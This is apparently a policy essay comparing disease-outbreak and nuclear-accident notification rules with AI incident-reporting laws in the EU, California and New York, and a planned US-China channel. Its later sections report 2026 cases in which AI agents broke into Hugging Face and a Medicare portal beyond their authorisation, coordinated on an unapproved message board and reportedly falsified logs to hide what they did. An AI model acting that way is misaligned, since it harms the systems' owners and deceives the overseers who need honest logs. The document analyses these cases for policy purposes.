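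One reply is to leave the sequence file out of the warning and report only the cases and the laboratory's findings. The reporting country would keep its bargaining power, but foreign laboratories could not design tests. Other countries would be in the same position as in early January 2020, when they knew of the cluster in Wuhan but could not test travellers reliably.

Another reply is that companies still need samples to test many of their products, so countries that hold samples still have bargaining power. That power may not last, because once a virus has crossed a border, a company can get it from the next country. Omicron had reached the Netherlands before South Africa reported it, so South Africa would have had little to bargain with even if it had tried.

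The objection is therefore largely right for diseases that spread fast and for vaccines that companies design from genetic sequences. It is a good reason not to make countries give up sequences with no prospect of payment, but it doesn't apply to prompt reports of cases, since nobody can make a vaccine from a case count. Sequences need a separate rule, and the most promising is to pay countries after they share them.

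### Paying countries for what reporting costs them

None of these replies touches the 100 lost to travel bans. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, an earlier draft of their work, set out the choice more exactly. Their game has three players: a country, its trading partners as a group, and WHO. The country decides how much to spend on surveillance, with a subsidy from WHO. If it finds an outbreak, it decides whether to report. A report brings medical help and trade sanctions, and in the basic model silence brings neither. The country reports if

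S ≤ [p₁(0) − p₁(c)] × y

Here S is the loss from sanctions. The chance that the outbreak becomes a national epidemic is p₁(0) without help and p₁(c) with an amount of help c. Finally, y is the deaths such an epidemic would cause in that country, measured in the same units as S. As an illustration, suppose help cuts the chance of an epidemic from 40 to 10 per cent and y is 200. Help is then worth 60 to the country. If S is 100, the country stays silent unless it is also paid at least 40 to report.

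The condition leaves out foreign deaths because the country counts only its own, so the country may hide an outbreak that would do enormous damage abroad. It also leaves out the surveillance subsidy. By the time the country has a positive test, the subsidy has already paid for detection and no longer affects the choice to report. Subsidies still matter, because most of the measured delay comes before anyone has noticed the outbreak, but they don't give a government that has noticed it a reason to report it.

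In the model, WHO also can't use medical help as a threat or a promise, because everyone knows it will decide on help after the report, when its best choice is to give as much as the outbreak requires. This is a reason to write rewards into binding rules before an outbreak, since countries would put little trust in a promise that WHO could change later.

The model also covers sanctions that trading partners impose on mere suspicion. In 2005, for example, Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries because of bird flu, before it knew of outbreaks there. These precautionary bans can encourage reporting, because a country that already faces restrictions loses less by reporting an outbreak. But using them as policy would be awkward, because it would mean punishing countries that have no outbreak.

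Peru's experience shows why a country might hesitate to report an outbreak. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned its food. It lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity.

The 2009 summary in Resources suggests "perhaps financial transfers to offset the cost of reporting sanctions". This is the only middle position that directly addresses the fear of travel bans, but it has three practical problems.

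The first problem is finding someone to pay. Every trading partner gains from an early warning whether or not it contributes, so each would prefer that the others pay, and Malani and Laxminarayan expect this kind of free riding. WHO can't easily pay alone. According to Think Global Health, its members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027 together. One loss the size of Peru's, unadjusted for inflation, would take more than a third of a year's budget.

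Somebody then has to work out how much the report itself cost. Customers also react to disease without any official ban. French poultry consumption fell by 20 per cent in 2006 before anyone had found bird flu in France. A fund could avoid this problem by covering only losses from official restrictions that go beyond WHO's advice, which are relatively easy to document. But it would not then cover flights that airlines chose to cancel, as they did during the West African Ebola epidemic.

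Finally, the money may change behaviour in unwanted ways. According to the 2009 summary, countries with a strong capacity to control outbreaks may do less to prevent them, much as the prospect of a bailout can encourage a bank to lend recklessly. A promise of compensation could have a similar effect. Saak and Hennessy (2016), in *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies*, studied local agencies that ask a higher authority for scarce help. Because the authority can't grant every request, agencies may have a reason to be strategic about what they ask for. Paying only for confirmed outbreaks, and only for part of the loss, would limit both problems.

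An alternative is to charge the countries that impose the bans. In the 2007 model, if trading partners took more account of the harm their sanctions do, they would impose smaller ones, but expected deaths after a detected outbreak would rise because sanctions in the model slow the spread. That calculation assumes that countries are already reporting, so it leaves out the lives that earlier reports would save. Even so, it suggests that discouraging bans can do harm when the bans work.

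### Promising benefits before anyone is ill

The best evidence on rewards comes from meningitis in Africa, where a penalty and later a reward changed what a country could expect from reporting. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) collected the reports that 54 African countries made to WHO between 1966 and 2002.

In 1987 meningitis broke out during the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. Saudi Arabia then required pilgrims to be vaccinated, which cost about $55, more than many could afford. It reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries with the disease, so reporting cases could make life harder for a country's pilgrims. After a large epidemic in 1996, WHO formed a group that supplied subsidised vaccine to countries where a district's weekly cases passed a set threshold. A country therefore had to report its cases to get this vaccine.

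The researchers measured how the share of countries reporting any cases changed from year to year. Compared with the earlier trend, the share fell by about 5 percentage points a year under the Hajj rule and rose by about 6 points a year once the vaccine supply existed. Each change amounts to roughly three of the 54 countries a year. Measles reporting, which neither policy should have affected, showed no comparable change. Using measles as a control made the fall after the Hajj rule smaller and statistically weaker, but the later rise persisted.

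Most of the fall came from countries outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. The researchers think a country with few past cases could plausibly claim to have none, while nobody would have believed the same claim from a country in the belt.

This is compatible with legal separation, even though a reward tied to reports seems to have produced more of them. The threshold and the terms for the vaccine existed before any outbreak, so nobody negotiated over them during one and a ministry gained nothing by waiting, as in the third row of the table. Legal separation allows a warning to lead to help, as long as a dispute about help never excuses silence.

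The study records only whether a country reported any case in a year, so it can't show whether reports arrived sooner. WHO also introduced a standard method of reporting meningitis at the same time as the vaccine supply. The researchers doubt that the new method explains the rise, because it should have helped most inside the belt and the rise was larger outside it. But a country with a handful of cases would rarely pass the epidemic threshold, so it isn't obvious why the vaccine would have led it to report. The researchers say that an observational study can't prove the cause.

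Promising benefits to everyone according to need, as the amended IHR do during a PHEIC, also removes any gain from waiting. It gives no special reward for reporting, but it is fairer to a country whose outbreak spread from a neighbour. The difficulty is that the benefits may not exist yet. Meningitis vaccine already existed in 1996, so WHO could organise a supply, but there is no stockpile for a new virus. Advance promises are therefore most believable for known diseases, and WHO and its partners could extend them for those diseases without waiting for the PABS annex.

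### Sharing sequences now and collecting payment later

Under this approach, a country publishes the sequence at once, and companies that later sell a product based on it owe a payment. KEI has proposed one version. Public laboratories would get the data immediately, and a country would no longer have to choose between helping its neighbours and keeping its bargaining position.

Keeping the warning separate from the bargain has a weakness: the country that found the virus shares its sequence first and has to trust others to collect payment. Once the sequence is public, the country has nothing left to withhold if companies don't pay, so the arrangement depends heavily on a binding law in the main vaccine markets.

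The size and timing of the payment matter too. At the Cali Fund's indicative rate of 0.1 per cent of revenue, a company that sold $10 billion of a vaccine would owe $10 million, little more than 1 per cent of what Peru lost in 1991. Governments could set a much higher rate for pathogens. But money paid after the sales would arrive too late to buy vaccines during the outbreak, so the payment would have to come with a promise of doses. That combination seems the best answer to the sequence problem, but it needs more trust than governments have shown in the talks so far.

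### The two nuclear treaties of 1986

Governments have already put a duty to warn and an arrangement for help into separate treaties. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) negotiated one convention on early notification of accidents and another on assistance. IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records that the agency's General Conference adopted it at a special session of 24 to 26 September 1986. The same session adopted the notification convention.

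The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies to accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material and may affect another country's safety. The state must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and tell them what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send the data it has, such as the likely cause, the quantity released, the weather and the protective measures it is taking. The text does not make these duties depend on receiving help, and the notifying state earns no payment.

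Unlike the IHR, the treaty sets no limit in hours, but it also doesn't give the state a separate period to complete an assessment. The IAEA must notify other states "forthwith", whereas WHO may have to hold some information back. If a dispute isn't settled after a year of negotiation, either side can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, though a state can opt out of this when it joins, as North Korea did, according to the IAEA's list of declarations. A clause in the treaty also leaves the parties' duties under existing agreements on the same matters unchanged. The negotiators of the PABS annex could use a similar clause to protect the duty to report under the IHR.

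Having two separate treaties on nuclear accidents allowed the duty to warn to take effect first. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, a month after its adoption, and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The assistance convention followed on 26 February 1987 and has 128 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020). Critics of separation could reasonably find this worrying, since the help came later and fewer parties joined. But the gap was only four months, because both treaties were ready at the same time. The PABS annex isn't ready, and poor countries have no guarantee that it ever will be.

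The comparison's most important weakness is that a nuclear accident produces nothing a foreign company wants to buy, so a government has no reason to delay its notice while it negotiates a price. The nuclear treaties show that states will accept a duty to warn without being paid for it, but they can't show that a separate treaty keeps bargaining from delaying a warning.

Nor do they show that a binding duty makes warnings faster. The best-documented use of the notification convention is the Fukushima accident in Japan on 11 March 2011. IAEA (2011) gives the times in coordinated universal time:

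| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:46 | The earthquake strikes off Japan's east coast. |
| 06:42 | The IAEA's own seismic safety centre alerts its emergency system to possible damage at four nuclear plants. |
| 07:21 | The IAEA reaches Japan's official contact point. |
| 07:48 | The IAEA offers Japan help. |
| 08:06 | The IAEA publishes its first message to member states. |
| 20:02 | The IAEA publishes its first summary of conditions at the plants. |

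Other governments received an official message two hours and 20 minutes after the earthquake, and the first alert inside the IAEA came from people who monitor earthquakes. Radiation is also hard to hide. By the time of the report, 37 countries other than Japan had sent the IAEA their own monitoring data. A government that kept quiet about a large release would expect other countries to detect it, but for most diseases, other countries have no independent check that works so early.

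The IAEA called the accident very serious, but Japan reported it under Article 3, the voluntary clause, which says that states "may" notify when an accident falls outside the binding duty. That duty applies only if material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety, so a state has some room to decide that it doesn't apply. Five nuclear powers had also declared themselves ready to notify voluntarily, according to Egypt's declaration on ratifying the treaty.

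Japan did not invoke the assistance convention, although 22 countries and the European Commission offered help through the IAEA. The IAEA still sent liaison officers and a radiation monitoring team, because its emergency arrangements operate whether or not a state invokes either treaty. *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima* reported in June 2011 that experts who visited Japan had criticised it for not following the assistance convention. The IAEA also rehearses its emergency arrangements in large international exercises, and PreventionWeb's *Strengthening global nuclear emergency preparedness* announced registration for one in 2025. At Fukushima, practised contact points and outside monitoring probably did more for speed than the word "forthwith", because Japan did not use the clause that contains it.

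## What AI incident rules require developers to report, and what happened in 2026

No treaty like the 1986 nuclear convention covers accidents involving AI systems. Existing rules require companies to report to a state, national or European Union authority. The EU has two sets of rules. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company cannot hold back its report until it gets something in return, so these duties are unconditional in the same sense as the duty to report outbreaks. But most of them apply only after serious harm, and outside the EU they don't lead to one government warning another.

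### The EU's rules for models and for systems

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a model, which is the trained program, and a system, which is a product built on a model, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure.

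Under Article 55, a company must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025. The article sets no deadline in days, but the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) does. Companies that sign the code, as OpenAI has, promise a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act.

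The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a company to report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused a serious incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for some of them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 will therefore have little practical effect before then. It required the Commission to publish guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025, but the Commission had only a draft when it opened a consultation on 26 September, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article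 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an "early warning system" that would let authorities spot harmful patterns. A report that arrives 15 days after somebody has been harmed comes too late to prevent that harm, but several such reports might show that a product is dangerous before it harms many more people.

### California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that have trained a "frontier model", meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

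- somebody steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

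New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same four triggers, almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, with changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

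| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and the code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Similar harms, and under the code also serious cybersecurity breaches | Any of the four critical safety incidents | The same four |
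| Deadline | 15 days; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No undue delay; under the code, two, five, ten or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority, or in some cases the AI Office | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
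| Content | No fixed list in the article | Relevant information and possible remedies; under the code, also dates, harm, chain of events and the model involved | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use | The same |
| Logs or model access | Not part of the report; the company must cooperate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the inquiry | Under the code, a description of the material that shows the model's role | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but the office may require further information after an incident |
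| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | The same | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may pass reports to other parts of government | The same |

### What counts as an incident, and when the deadline starts

These triggers are much narrower than the IHR's test for outbreaks, which an event can meet while only a few people are ill. Most of the American triggers require an injury. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would not have to report the theft as a weights incident in either state, even though the danger would come from how the thieves later used the copy. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers includes loss of property in the same trigger, so the narrower wording for company reports may well be deliberate.

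Only the fourth trigger, deception by the model, can apply before anyone is harmed. The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Both conditions leave a company room to argue. A company that catches its model deceiving it must decide whether both are met, with no flowchart like the one in the IHR to guide it.

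The starting point of the deadline matters as much as its length. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A developer therefore can't gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished, as a government might under the IHR. California counts 15 days from "discovering" the incident but does not define the word.

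Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 of facts that make a qualifying incident probable, and finishes its investigation on 20 March. It must report to New York by 4 March. California's deadline would be 16 March if discovery means the first strong evidence, but 4 April if it means the end of the investigation. The first reading seems more natural, especially since developers may amend a report later, but a company's lawyers could argue for the second.

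Both states also accept reports from the public. Officials must review developers' reports but "may" review public ones, whereas WHO must assess unofficial reports of outbreaks. Victims of an AI incident can notice it before the developer does, as happened in July 2026, so it would make sense for the states to treat victims' reports as seriously as developers' reports.

### What a company gains by reporting

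Developers receive no payment and no protection from liability for reporting an incident. SB 53's duties add to those in other laws and do not limit anyone's legal remedies, so a person injured by a model can still sue a developer that reported promptly. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill containing the final RAISE Act, has a similar clause. The bill creates no new right for private people to sue over violations, and it lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, but both provisions apply whether or not the developer reported.

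The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 bars lawsuits that rest solely on the submission of a required report. Neither state's AI law has a comparable clause.

Journalists and competitors cannot obtain a company's report through a public-records request, but the report can reach officials who may take the company to court. California's Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue for penalties. A lawyer advising a developer would probably write the first report with a possible lawsuit in mind, which may make it short.

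The other incentive to report is the penalty for not reporting. In California, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but does not face these penalties if it fails to. A million dollars is very little to a company with billions in revenue. Large developers probably worry more about bad publicity, or about a later lawsuit revealing that they knew of an incident and said nothing.

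The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. This is a much stronger incentive than the American penalties. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines only on 2 August 2026.

Under both American laws, a developer can comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if state officials approve one that is at least as strict. New York would still receive a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities. California's law does not require a copy, so the state could end up without its own record of incidents.

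### Whether one government must warn another

An AI system can do damage in a country where its developer has no office, so the reports described so far may reach the wrong government. EU members come closest to a duty to warn each other. Under Article 73, national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident "immediately", whether or not they have acted on it. They do so under EU product-safety rules, which include a system for alerting other members. This arrangement will matter mostly from December 2027 and does not extend to countries outside the EU. In the United States, officials in California and New York "may" pass reports to other authorities but don't have to.

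An older duty in general international law might apply. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters. A government that knew an AI system on its territory was attacking another country's hospitals might owe a similar warning. But no court has applied the case to AI, and the duty would not help if the government did not know about the attack. It may not know if the developer has no duty to report. If an AI system contributed to an outbreak of disease, the IHR would require a warning whatever the outbreak's origin.

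The only arrangement between governments specifically about AI incidents is between the United States and China, and it is not finished. On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told reporters that his government had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Five days later Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington by agreeing on a channel.

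According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used nearly the same words but called them "AI incidents". The two governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, while China expected it "in" November.

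Taken literally, the statements commit each side to creating a channel and continuing to talk, but not to using the channel when an incident happens. According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which relied on the Russian state broadcaster RT, neither government had explained what counts as an AI incident, how the channel would operate or which agency would use it.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent mentioned an agreement between the US and China to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that he thought either side should be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. The ability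 to send a warning does not create a duty to send one, and public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that the details were still to be settled. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent afterwards told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That separate promise about weapons does not settle when to send a warning.

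In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both governments need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents before the two can agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger could produce many warnings about minor events, but a threshold of serious harm could leave out a break-in that damaged nothing.

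Triolo's first condition is only partly met. The United States has state reporting laws but no general federal duty to report, and the state laws let officials keep reports to themselves. An American official might therefore never hear of an incident, and a hotline would then be useless, however well staffed.

The two governments also have reasons to distrust what they hear from each other. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models on a large scale. China called the accusation "groundless". Trump has also ruled out sharing American advances in AI with China. A brief warning that an agent is attacking hospitals reveals little about how the model works, so both sides could send one without giving up an advantage. A request for the model's logs would be harder to grant. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on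 how it protects sensitive information.

### The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The break-in happened during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. OpenAI and outside investigators later published detailed accounts, so the order of events is fairly clear.

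| Date | Who knew or said what | Days since 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that it has suffered an attack. | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them. | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish reports. | 46 |

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public warning on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. Other companies could then start checking their own systems, but they did not yet know that the attacker was a group of AI agents, and nobody could ask OpenAI to stop them. The July dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

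It isn't clear that any incident law required OpenAI to report the breach. If the attack injured nobody and did less than a billion dollars of damage, as seems likely, only SB 53's fourth trigger could apply, which covers a model that deceives its developer. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. The trigger excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit" it, but the breach happened during an evaluation of hacking ability, which does not necessarily qualify. OpenAI would still have had grounds to dispute whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

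If the incident qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, California's deadline for reporting it was 4 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July if its law had been in force. The EU code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, so that deadline would have been 25 July if the EU rules covered the models in the test. These reports are confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed any. All three deadlines start only once the developer knows of the incident, so none would have required a report before Hugging Face's announcement.

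METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

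Nobody could have learned this from a first report or from Hugging Face's servers alone. Hugging Face could record what the agents did to its systems, but not why they did it. For that, investigators needed the agents' messages and a record of their reasoning, which the company running the agents normally holds. No incident law gave METR or Redwood a right to OpenAI's records, so they needed OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI had a large say in the terms. This limited how independent they could be. Investigators who rely on a company's consent may do careful and critical work, but they can't be sure they have seen everything, and the company can refuse next time.

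Hugging Face announced the attack before the outside investigation began, so the investigation did not delay the warning. Bargaining over access to records may have delayed the explanation, however. Thirty-seven days passed between OpenAI's discovery of its own role and the publication of the reports, and any negotiation would have fallen largely in that period. The explanation mattered because other developers needed to know how isolated agents had managed to cooperate before they could look for the same behaviour in their own tests.

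### The Australian Medicare portal, June to September 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. VOA cites it, along with the Hugging Face breach, as a recent example of the danger that the American and Chinese governments want to discuss.

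If OpenAI learned of the access on 1 August, 44 of the 84 days passed before it knew and 40 after. If it learned on 31 August, 74 passed before and ten after. So at least half of the delay came before the company knew about the access, and a stricter deadline would not have shortened that part. Better monitoring of the agents or the portal might have.

The delay after OpenAI knew is harder to excuse. OpenAI took between ten and 40 days to tell Australian officials that one of its agents had entered their system. That is a long time to send an email, and the government needed to know quickly so that it could check its records and close the security gap. The reason for the delay isn't clear from the dates. OpenAI may have been checking whether the access was real, taking legal advice, or dealing with the Hugging Face investigation, which was at its busiest in August. It may also have been reluctant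 to announce another embarrassment.

Bargaining is a poor explanation, because a company that has entered a government's health portal can demand little in return for admitting it. It mostly risks losing things such as contracts, customers and the goodwill of regulators. In this respect OpenAI was like a country that fears travel bans. Negotiations over logs or model access could begin only after Australian officials knew there was something to investigate.

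The access probably did not meet any of the American triggers, since nobody has reported deaths, injuries or enormous damage. The table shows when a first report would have been due under each rule if the event had qualified, using the earliest and latest possible dates in August.

| Rule | OpenAI learns on 1 August | OpenAI learns on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September |
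| EU code, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August | 5 September |
| California, 15 days | 16 August | 15 September |
| What happened | 10 September | 10 September |

New York's deadline would have brought the report forward by seven to 37 days. California's might have made no difference, because a company that learned of the access in the last days of August could have waited until after 10 September and still met it. But these reports would have gone to officials in Albany, Brussels or Sacramento, and no law would have required those officials to tell Australia.

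Anthropic, like OpenAI, discovered such events late. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach was at least 91 days old when the public heard of it. Three cases are too few for an average, and researchers know only of the incidents that companies or victims have disclosed. Still, the three cases resemble the outbreak data, in which most of the measured delay comes before anyone has noticed the outbreak.

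### Separate routes to logs and model access

In the EU, separate provisions cover incident notices and the evidence behind them. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from a model's provider. If those are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 92 does not mention model weights, so a company could argue that it need not hand over a copy of them if the Commission can test the model remotely.

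The Commission must give its reasons for requesting access and set a deadline, and it can fine a company that refuses. It can use these powers without an incident report, and a company can't delay its report by disputing a request for access. The Commission could use them after learning of an event from the press, as it might have done with the Hugging Face breach. It would still need to know which records to ask for, and a request, a reply and an evaluation could take months.

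For high-risk systems, Article 21 lets a national authority obtain automatically generated logs on a reasoned request, to the extent the provider controls them. Providers must generally keep those logs for at least six months. If these rules had applied to the Medicare access, the logs would still have existed when Australia heard of it, but if the company had taken seven months to notice, it could already have deleted them. The EU has postponed this part of the Act. Until it takes effect, investigators may find that a company has already deleted the logs they need.

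SB 53 does not let the state's emergency office inspect logs or a model. The attorney general could seek evidence in court after suing, but that is slow. New York's office may consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information", which could include logs, but it would first have to write a rule, which a developer might challenge.

Governments also get access to models by agreement. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on a similar voluntary basis. Because the institutes' staff already know the models and work with the developers, they could probably start investigating an incident sooner than an authority without that experience. But the agreements are for testing models,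 and testing a released model does not show what one copy of it did on 18 June. Investigators would need the logs of that run, which the company may decline to give.

Developers have also offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development to strengthen safety, and Anthropic committed to "embedded" third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

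| Route | What investigators may get | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, Articles 91 and 92 | Documents, information, access to the model, source code | Only at the risk of a fine |
| National authorities in the EU, Article 21, once the high-risk duties apply | Automatically generated logs of high-risk systems | Not lawfully, if the request is properly reasoned |
| New York's office | Post-incident information, if the office writes a rule | Depends on the rule |
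| National AI institutes | Models for testing, under agreements | Yes, by declining or leaving the agreement |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company's arrangement with them allows | Yes |
| An investigation such as METR's | Records that the company agrees to show | Yes |

Embedded evaluators could be the fastest source of evidence, because they would be working inside the company when something went wrong and might notice it before its managers did. If an evaluator had been reading the agents' messages in July, OpenAI might have found out before the 20th whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Whether the evaluator could then have told a government would have depended on a confidentiality clause in a contract the company had helped to write. Neither state's law requires outside evaluators to report anything.

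## How the same separation could be drawn for AI incidents

Under the American and EU rules on AI incidents, a developer first reports to an official body, which may be in a different country from the victim. A separation like the one in outbreak law would also require the developer to warn anyone whose systems its AI may have entered or damaged, whatever the two sides later agree about logs, access to the model or compensation. This would be hard to arrange, mostly because an AI developer differs from a health ministry in several ways.

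### Earlier comparisons with outbreaks

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside infectious disease epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. One step, modelled on the IHR's list of diseases that a state must always report, escalates three events before anyone has confirmed harm: a model helps somebody with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. When the researchers ran ten documented incidents through the procedure, five reached the top level, two produced an alert, and three produced neither. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge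 that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues borrowed from epidemic surveillance to sort AI incidents into six phases. For self-driving cars, they compared the phases inferred from a public incident database with those inferred from the reports that California requires companies to file. Agreement was barely better than chance (0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The comparison covers only one industry, but it suggests that a public database is a poor substitute for compulsory reports.

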